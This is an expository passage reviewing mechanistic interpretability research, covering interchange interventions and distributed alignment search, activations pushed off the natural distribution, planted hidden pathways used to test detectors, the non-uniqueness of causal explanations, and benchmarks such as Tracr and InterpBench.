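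The third neuron of the small copying network is an example. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part because lowering the second neuron by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the one neuron that carries the signal.

However, the output falls only because the remaining vector is shorter. The swap formula assumes a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Rescaling therefore removes the drop, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop larger.

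The rescaled test has a different weakness. In this network, removing the disconnected part of the misleading diagonal leaves a vector that points the same way, so the diagonal passes too. Neither version of the test separates the genuine direction from the misleading one, so the broader objection is correct for the small network. The GPT-2 results are better supported because they also include the whole-activation swap and the random MLP.

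The reply by Wu and colleagues also criticises the experiments. In the layer 8 MLP, the learned direction changed the model's answer as predicted in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a swap can get a high score by removing much of the model's preference for the right name, even if no answers change. For example, if a swap lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score is about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same.

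This warning about the score is fair, but GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference. On average, it assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, reduces the ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads normally send the signal together.

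The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The team trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so swapping along it only had to produce one known answer. Finding such a direction is evidence for little more than the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

Wu and colleagues then ran DAS on the name task themselves. It reached 70% IIA in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Within layer 8, IIA was 11% before the attention heads, 48% in their combined output and 69% at the end of the layer. No single head scored above 0%, but when the team left out one head at a time, the two that earlier work had identified mattered most. Both teams therefore agree on where the model holds the order of the names.

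They still disagree about what a successful swap in the MLP means. In the two-dimensional example, we could say that the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both hold the variable and that their effects on the output normally cancel. A swap along one diagonal stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out this description and that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation. They consider the description implausible because it would apply to nearly every MLP between the heads that send a signal and those that receive it.

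Their argument is convincing if the claim is that this MLP normally helps the model track the order of the names. If the claim is only that a researcher can influence the answer through the MLP, the swap supports it whichever description we choose.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues looked for unnatural activations in three common methods: DAS, mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of input to an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features. For each method, the team measured how far the altered activations, as a group, would have to move to match natural ones. This distance was always greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The team didn't count how many interventions left the natural distribution.

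An unnatural activation can be harmless. Later layers may ignore the change, or they may use only whether a number is positive. In the second case, replacing 2 with 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never occurs with the activation's other values.

A harmful departure, which the paper calls *pernicious*, activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The paper's example has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its total input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show the result of adding it to the two class B activations.

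| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations change the answer to A, but one does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who checked only the answers would count both as equally successful.

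The effect can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third class, C. The altered activation still gives A in most contexts, but in some it gives C, even though no ordinary input produces C in those contexts. Testing in a few contexts could easily miss this.

Whether a departure from the network's normal states is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Activating unit 3 undermines the claim that the intervention reproduces how the network normally recognises class A, but not the claim that the intervention can make the network answer "A".

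### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^{*}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^{*})\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the activation after the swap, and $h^{*}$ is the average activation over real inputs with the variable values the swap should produce. For example, if the swap should produce "above the lower bound, below the upper bound", $h^{*}$ is averaged over inputs for which both are true. The penalty grows as the two activations differ more in position or direction, and $\varepsilon$ sets its weight.

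On the price task from the Alpaca study, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The dataset contained few inputs with exactly the values needed for $h^{*}$, so the team had to generate more. Causal scrubbing has the same difficulty with variables that rarely take the same value twice.

One version used only the penalty, applied separately to each variable's subspace. In a small artificial task with ten classes, it cut the distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 alignments, the distance in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

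The penalty reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and the team notes that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. They don't give a general way to tell the two kinds apart. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. It flags an activation that is far from the natural average relative to the usual spread, and labels it harmful if the intervention also had a sizeable effect. But a correct swap should have a sizeable effect too, so the rule doesn't show whether the effect came from the normal mechanism.

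### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Researchers usually can't check such labels, because they don't know which pathways a real model uses. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total.

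Each planted unit reads one direction in a later layer and activates only when the value along that direction exceeds a threshold. The threshold is just above the highest value reached on any benchmark prompt, so the unit never affects the model's ordinary answers to those prompts. An intervention can push the value over the threshold, and the unit then changes the output. Repeating the intervention with the units switched off shows whether its success depended on them.

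There were four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally inactive. The second drives one of the model's existing neurons outside its usual range, and the third does the same to 64 neurons. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination of their values is unnatural.

Their main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

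### Why distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations identifies harmful swaps, as it would if these were simply the most unnatural ones. Among successful interventions, they compared those that depend on a planted pathway with genuine successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random success of the first kind above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

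On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local pattern of natural activations scored 0.21–0.46, so successes that used the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the verb task, neither measure scored above 0.62. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses, which adjusts for the spread in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across the two tasks.

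Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Makelov and colleagues' construction has a similar property. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping an activation along one direction never moves it further than swapping the whole activation would, but can still activate a dormant pathway.

Liu and Chen's own detector repeats the intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the preference for that answer shrinks, the intervention depended on unusual activity. The detector scored 0.82–1.00 for the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their ranges. A high score was to be expected for the normally silent units, because the detector does almost the same thing there as switching the pathway off.

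The pathway that keeps every neuron in range is a harder test. The detector scored only 0.39–0.70 on it in the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73–0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task, which is no better than guessing.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

DAS readily used the hidden pathways when they were present during its training. The table shows the share of its successes in which a planted pathway accounted for more than half of the preference for the chosen answer.

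| Model | Pronouns, out of range | Pronouns, in range | Verbs, out of range | Verbs, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

For out-of-range pathways, 81–100% of the successes on the pronoun task therefore came mainly through a mechanism the model never uses on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The shares for verbs in GPT-2 are lower, possibly because a stronger natural signal makes DAS less likely to use the planted one. These figures show that IIA can be high even when it depends almost entirely on the wrong mechanism, but they don't estimate how often DAS misleads researchers in practice, because Liu and Chen chose how strong the planted pathways were.

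In another experiment, they prevented DAS from using the direction it had learned in the unmodified model or any of the 32 directions in which activations vary most. DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of the pronoun examples with out-of-range pathways, and 76–100% of those successes relied mainly on the planted units.

On GPT-2, they then added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. With the penalty, unrestricted DAS succeeded slightly less often for out-of-range pathways on the pronoun task (87–89% of the time instead of 94–98%), but the share of its successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty couldn't steer the restricted version towards the normal mechanism, because that version wasn't allowed to use the directions that carry it. Of its remaining successes, 92–100% still came through the planted pathways.

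### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the detector to the four models without planted pathways. They looked for successes in which unusual activity contributed a stronger preference for an answer than the model typically has on ordinary prompts. With standard methods, including DAS, these were at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task.

They then restricted DAS again, this time excluding only its usual direction and the direction of greatest variation. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes relied on detectably unusual activity. The model probably spreads the genuine signal over more directions than the two they excluded.

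In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the same restricted search produced 154 successes on the verb task, and 49 of them relied on unusual activity, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these cases occurred at the last word, in layer 20, and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism well enough to confirm that they bypass it.

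The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that the detector can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was out-of-range, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. The detector also checks only MLP neurons at the last position, so it misses pathways through attention heads or earlier words. In the two largest models, it checked only about every other one of the later layers. When the detector limits a neuron, later components can also compensate, which distorts the detector's estimate of how much the answer depended on that neuron.

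## How many different algorithms can pass the test

Even when every swap works through the network's normal pathways, more than one algorithm may predict the results. If two different algorithms both have an IIA of 100%, we can't tell from the score which one the network runs.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks by asking whether the field's own tests leave only one explanation of a given behaviour. Under their definition, two explanations conflict if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

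### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

The team trained networks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The team searched it in two ways.

In one search, the team started from the network and checked whether each possible subnetwork still computed XOR after they removed all the neurons and connections outside it. They found 85 circuits that did. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose result matches the neuron's activation. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

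The other search started from algorithms and used interchange interventions. The team took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, tried assigning the intermediate gates to every group of neurons, and measured IIA for each assignment. Both algorithms reached 100%, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

Later experiments covered many more networks and tested every suitable algorithm up to a fixed depth. With three neurons per layer and a single gate to learn, a network matched 2.7 algorithms on average and had about 10 perfect alignments. In experiments that varied network size, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

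### Explanations that differ only on paper

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every perfect alignment they found. Four of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR fit the network, including "at least one input is 1, and not both are" and "it is false that both inputs are 1 or neither is". These two formulas use the same neurons, and differ only in whether a neuron's high activation is labeled "at least one" or its low activation is labeled "neither". A swap copies the activation regardless of its label, so no swap could distinguish the two formulas.

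The other two formulas are a similar pair. Both compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1, which is redundant. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms, one of which is the other with this extra check added.

The same list also places "at least one input is 1" at either of two neurons. A hand-made network shows how both placements can score 100%. For inputs *x* and *y*, its neurons hold

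$$H_1 = H_2 = (x \text{ or } y), \qquad H_3 = 2 - x - y$$

and it outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 2.5. The algorithm stores *P*, "at least one is 1", and *Q*, "not both are 1", and outputs 1 if both are true. We can place *P* at *H*₁ or at *H*₂, with *Q* at *H*₃. Each alignment passes all 32 swaps of a single variable.

Both alignments fail in the same way when we swap both variables at once. With (0, 1) as the base and both *P* and *Q* taken from (0, 0), the first alignment sets *H*₁ to 0 and *H*₃ to 2, while *H*₂ stays at 1. The sum is 3 and the network outputs 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 because *P* is false. If we assign *P* to *H*₁ and *H*₂ together, every swap succeeds, so the network stores one variable in two places. Méloux and colleagues score each variable separately, so some of their rival locations may also be copies of a single variable.

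The much larger count of circuit readings comes from a weaker criterion, which checks only that the gates match the activations on ordinary inputs. In one circuit, the output neuron could compute "not the first" or "the second and not the first", where "first" and "second" are the two neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when both neurons are 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. A swap could create that combination and show which gate is right.

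### What changes the count

The team also looked for conditions that leave fewer explanations.

| Change | Perfect alignments | Circuit readings |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 5 neurons per layer | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 |
| More gates learned at once | Falls, up to 4 gates | Falls, up to 4 gates |
| Noise added to training inputs | No clear change | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 |
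| Longer training, to a lower loss | Slightly fewer algorithms fit | No clear change once the loss is below 0.1 |
| Unbalanced training data | No clear change | Rises |

Learning several gates probably reduces the number of rival explanations because the network has fewer neurons to spare for each gate. Large language models have far more neurons than the smallest networks but also far more to learn, so these experiments can't predict whether a language model would have more or fewer rival explanations.

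As a step towards larger networks, the team trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that work. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits. This shows that circuits aren't unique in a network trained on real images, but it doesn't establish how many algorithms would pass interchange interventions in it.

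Choosing the smallest explanation rules out those with unnecessary parts, but more than one may remain. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest that researchers could instead accept several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. But accepting several explanations doesn't settle which steps the network performs.

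### An alignment map that does the computing

The alignments in this study assign variables to whole neurons. DAS also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible function as an alignment map. A flexible enough map can carry out steps that the network never performs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small circuit that shows how this can happen. The circuit solves hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects described earlier. One variable, *D*₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, *D*₂, holds the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Nothing else in the circuit uses *D*₁, so swapping its value has no effect on the output. The circuit also has no variable for whether the second pair matches.

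Now re-express the two variables as

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = (D_1 \text{ equals } D_2)$$

The answer is true when both pairs match or neither does, so comparing the answer with the first check recovers the second check. *B*₂ therefore encodes whether the second pair matches, and the re-expressed circuit looks like the textbook algorithm.

Suppose that in the base input the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Then *D*₁ is true, *D*₂ is false and *B*₂ is false. We take *B*₁ from a source whose first pair doesn't match, and leave *B*₂ unchanged. When we convert back, *D*₁ and *D*₂ must differ because *B*₂ is false. *D*₁ is now false, so *D*₂ must be true, and the circuit outputs "true". The algorithm predicts the same answer, because neither pair matches. But the map computed this answer and wrote it into *D*₂, and the circuit only copied it.

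### Any algorithm can fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for almost any combination of network and algorithm. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another. This is true of texts and digital images, even if the list never ends.
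2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that respect the order of the steps, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

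The team prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, even though this assumption seems the most demanding. A layer could easily discard details that don't matter, but when the team ran 1.28 million inputs through a trained network for hierarchical equality, they found no two with the same activations.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since each input produces different activations, we can number the inputs and choose a map in which each coordinate alone determines the input's number. We can then look up any variable of the algorithm from the coordinate assigned to it, whatever the network computes.

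A swap now produces coordinates that point to two different inputs. No ordinary run does this, so we can choose which activation the combination maps back to. We work out the algorithm's answer for that swap and choose an unused activation that makes the network give the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that an activation giving this answer exists. A small enough change to that activation won't change the answer, so infinitely many activations work and an unused one is always available. The spare coordinate preserves the information that later steps need.

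An odd hypothesis about the network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* is that it computes *X* = *a* − *b* and then outputs *X* + 2*b* + *c*. This algorithm always gives the right total. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and *X* taken from (6, 4, 1), it predicts 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The map reads "(6, 4, 1)" from one coordinate and "(1, 2, 3)" from the spare one, looks up 9, and supplies an activation that makes the network output 9. The same method works for any other algorithm that gives the right totals, because the map contains a complete table of the algorithm's answers.

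Causal scrubbing is open to a similar problem because it lets researchers rewrite the network's graph, for example by applying a reversible map to a layer and then undoing it.

### Untrained networks that pass

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity on the same swaps. The simplest maps assigned variables to whole neurons, and the next used rotations, as in DAS. The most complex were reversible neural networks, whose size they could vary.

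The networks used for the hierarchical equality task had three layers of 16 neurons. Rotations reproduced the original differences between layers, whereas the most complex maps scored nearly 100% in all three. These complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations scored lower on the random network, and their scores rose gradually as it was trained.

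Even the complex maps failed for one hypothesized algorithm, in which the network stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%. The maps reached at most 55% even on their training data of 1.28 million swaps, though they exceeded 99% when they had only 1,000 swaps to fit. The theorem's map may well exist here, but it would have to be more complicated than any the team trained.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the person giving something was named first or second. The team swapped half the dimensions of a middle layer in models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Complex maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialized models of every size.

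Only the two larger models learned the task. The complex maps also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained smaller models, though less accurately than with models that had random weights. The team suggests that late training makes the activations of small models point in similar directions, which would make the information harder for a map to extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, even before that point, so its scores didn't show when the model learned the task. Rotations scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

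The theorem doesn't cover these results because its fifth assumption rules out models that can't do the task. That assumption is needed for runs without a swap, where the map converts an activation and converts it back unchanged, so the network gives its own answer. During a swap, the map can supply an answer that the network couldn't have computed on its own.

### Allowing only linear maps

One response is to allow only rotations. A rotation of 16 neurons can't store a table of answers, because it has only 120 adjustable numbers and treats every input in the same way. But it can still favour one of two algorithms that always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to check whether (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) is true, where each letter says whether a pair of vectors matches. When they used rotations to look for the two bracketed conditions in the later layers, IIA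 was only about 50%. It was higher for an algorithm that stores *Q* and "*P* or *R*", then checks that both are true.

This restriction is justified only if networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, facts and syntax, among other things. But most of these studies looked only for linear representations, so they can't show that other kinds are rare.

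Some of the evidence against linearity is weaker than it looks. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that an intervention swaps both dimensions together. Researchers also found that non-linear probes recover sentence structure better than linear ones of the same size, but a probe doesn't show that the model uses what it recovers. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed to store the board non-linearly until later work found a linear representation.

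The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the distance along that direction encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. Suppose an A in first place adds 100 along the A direction and an A in second place adds 1. The network then stores the sequence AA as 101. Changing only the first symbol requires separating the 100 from the 1, which no rotation can do because both lie on the same line. A researcher who allowed only rotations would reject a true hypothesis about these networks.

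Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Rotations are therefore a reasonable default for such models, but if a search with rotations fails, the model may still store the variable in another form.

Restricting alignments to linear maps also doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues counted only alignments that use whole neurons. DAS also permits rotations, so it would allow all of those competing alignments. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may add something that the model lacks.

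### New inputs and simpler maps

The theorem's construction relies on a table of answers, so a map built that way should fail when tested on inputs that aren't in the table. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the complex map no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and rotations scored reasonably well.

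This is the study's most encouraging result for interchange interventions, because it separates a model that can do the task from one that can't. But testing on new inputs doesn't always separate them. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the test inputs were also new, since the objects were vectors of random numbers, and the complex maps still scored over 80% on the random network. The maps must have learned a general way to extract the equalities, which is part of the task, because they can't have memorised vectors they hadn't seen.

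The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that makes a method learned by the map fail while the network's own method still works. New names were enough for Pythia. Another task might require longer sentences, a different format or another language, and researchers can't be sure in advance which change will distinguish the two methods. If the network itself fails on the new inputs, a low score is weak evidence of how it handles familiar ones.

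Researchers can also test how complex a map has to be to pass. In the largest Pythia model, only the more complex maps worked at the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% accuracy later, and rotations came close by the end. The map had to do less of the computation as the model learned the task. A simple control is to run the same map on an untrained copy of the model. Rotations score much higher on the trained model than on the untrained copy, but the eight-layer map scores no higher.

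Researchers still don't agree on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a rotation scores 86% and a small non-linear map scores 95%, the extra nine points could come from a variable that the network stores non-linearly, or from the map's own computation. Researchers who work with probes had the same problem, and tried measuring how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and penalizing probes that take longer to describe. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved. They lean towards the linear account of Pythia because the accuracy of rotations tracks the model's performance, but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

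### What makes a mapping legitimate

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system runs a program becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues see Sutter's theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even when the mapping has to respect interventions.

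They define implementation relative to a set of permitted translations. A network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation turns the network into a model of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. The set could contain only linear functions, or all reversible ones. They are willing to accept even the unrestricted version as a minimal definition, because anyone who has the translation can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms.

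But a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that we usually want to predict how a system will behave beyond the small sample we have seen, including after further training, rather than to understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A mapping is explanatory if it helps us make such predictions.

For example, suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the two pairs and then compares the results, we would expect the child to also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell them apart. In a language model, a subspace for comparing prices should still work when the prices are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The paper cites evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

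This account explains why the theorem's table of answers seems illegitimate, since the table makes no predictions beyond its own entries. It also doesn't assume that all networks are linear. However, it gives little guidance until researchers have tested the predictions. The authors expect a mapping to generalise if it uses representations native to the system's workings, but those are what the researcher is trying to find. They also expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

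Predicting a network's behaviour doesn't always reveal which algorithm it uses. Two algorithms that are correct on all inputs give the same answers, so a network that makes no mistakes could be using either. We can tell them apart by behaviour only if they imply different errors or different effects of further training. Prediction is useful for the circuit that averages its bracket count, because averaging implies a particular error on long lists.

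The paper also overstates how hard the unrestricted maps were to find. It says reversible neural networks couldn't learn the required interventions, which is true for the hypothesis about the first object's identity. But the same kind of map scored over 80% on the random equality network and 100% on random Pythia models.

### Stating the assumptions

If a result depends on which maps are allowed, readers need to know what the researchers assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want this to become a rule for all mechanistic interpretability papers that make causal claims. Such a paper should:

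- say in its abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that is supposed to establish it
- list the assumptions this requires
- test at least one of them
- explain how the conclusions would change if they were false

The standard comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the conditions under which their data would show it. Economists still argue about those conditions, but stating them makes clear what the disagreement is about. Lin and Liu summarise their complaint about interpretability as "Validation is not identification". IIA measures the results of the swaps, and concluding from a high score that the network runs the algorithm requires further assumptions.

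They name two assumptions for studies of causal abstraction. The correspondence between the network and the algorithm must hold under intervention, and gradient descent must find real alignments rather than statistical artefacts. The results from untrained networks directly challenge the second assumption. Neither concerns linearity, which Sutter's theorem shows to be at least as important.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one person read 10 well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three did so in part.

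In the second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. It also reports that none had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known whether the full papers had one. They agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is not far above chance. The audit's interpretation is that current papers are unclear, but the coding rules could equally have been unclear.

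Some ratings in the first audit are also debatable. The audit lists the Alpaca study by Wu, Geiger and others as having no test that could have proved its claim false, but Alpaca's alignment could have failed the study's transfer tests, as the untrained model's alignment did.

The proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts, and it takes little effort to follow. The Alpaca study could have stated its assumption that the result of each price comparison lies in a linear subspace at the position searched. It could have added that if this assumption is false, the low scores for the midpoint and range algorithms are not evidence against them. Such a statement lets other researchers see which assumption to test next, though it doesn't reduce the number of algorithms that fit.

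## Checking the tests against networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can check whether a test has accepted the right algorithm only if they already know which algorithm the network runs. They have therefore built networks with known algorithms, either by compiling a program into the weights or by training a network until it follows a chosen algorithm.

### Compiled programs and trained copies

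*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers write the code in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. One program ranks each number in a list by counting how many of the others are smaller. The compiler assigns each step to particular components, so researchers know the correct alignment as well as the correct algorithm.

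Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that these networks never pack several features into the same neurons. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

*Interchange intervention training* produces more realistic networks. Researchers choose the algorithm and the alignment first, then adjust the network's weights to minimise

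$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{Loss}\big(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b),\; A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

This loss resembles the DAS objective, but DAS keeps the weights fixed and learns the alignment. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which introduced the training method, proves that an algorithm with one intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network if the loss is zero.

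The two-input network with an IIA of 81.25%, described earlier, shows what the training corrects. The network outputs "true" if its two hidden neurons sum to more than 1. On the input (1, 1), they hold 0.50 and 0.55, which sum to 1.05. Each neuron should depend on only one input, but 0.05 of its value here comes from the other input. If the base is (0, 1), where the second neuron holds 0.50, and we copy in the first neuron's value of 0.45 from (1, 0), the sum is only 0.95. The network then outputs "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". One training step on this swap fixes the problem.

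### A perfect IIA with parts left over

Gupta and colleagues found that this training has a gap. It swaps only the parts that the alignment assigns to a variable, so the rest of the network can still affect the answer. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* and adds 2, and the network works as follows:

```
network:     A = 3x    B = x    C = x    output = A + 2 + B − C
hypothesis:  A = 3x                      output = A + 2
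```

With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 4 as the source, swapping A gives 14, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap at A also gives the predicted output, so IIA is 100%. But swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8. Causal scrubbing would normally miss this change too, because it takes B and C from the same random input and their effects cancel.

The team's *strict* version of the training adds a penalty whenever swapping components outside the algorithm changes a correct answer. They used it to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow programs written for Tracr and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Networks trained without the penalty also reached 100% IIA, but swapping components outside the algorithm often changed their answers. So a perfect IIA doesn't show that the unmapped parts are irrelevant,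 even in a network trained to pass the test.

Strictly trained networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary networks, but their known answers may be partly wrong. Setting the components outside the circuit to their average values did not change the output, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) sometimes changed it. Gupta and colleagues note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although zero ablation is also widely considered unreliable.

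### What the benchmarks have shown

So far, researchers have used these networks mainly to compare methods that search for circuits. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC identified the true connections better than three of the four other methods and about as well as the fourth. An earlier comparison, based on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and one of those three methods.

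*MIB* also includes a small model with a known circuit for indirect object identification. Its score for this model is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Patching each connection and measuring its exact effect scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. The best method, which only approximates these effects, scored 0.81. Yet on GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit, the exact method was best at finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. This suggests that a method's success at reproducing behaviour is not reliable evidence that it finds the right connections. However, one small model can't establish a general pattern, and the exact method used fewer examples because it is slow.

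The benchmark's other track measures IIA in ordinary language models. One hypothesis it tests is that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. The benchmark uses pairs of questions that separate these two variables. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, and the source question labels its options W to Z, with the second option, X, as the answer. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", and swapping in its letter should make the model answer "X".

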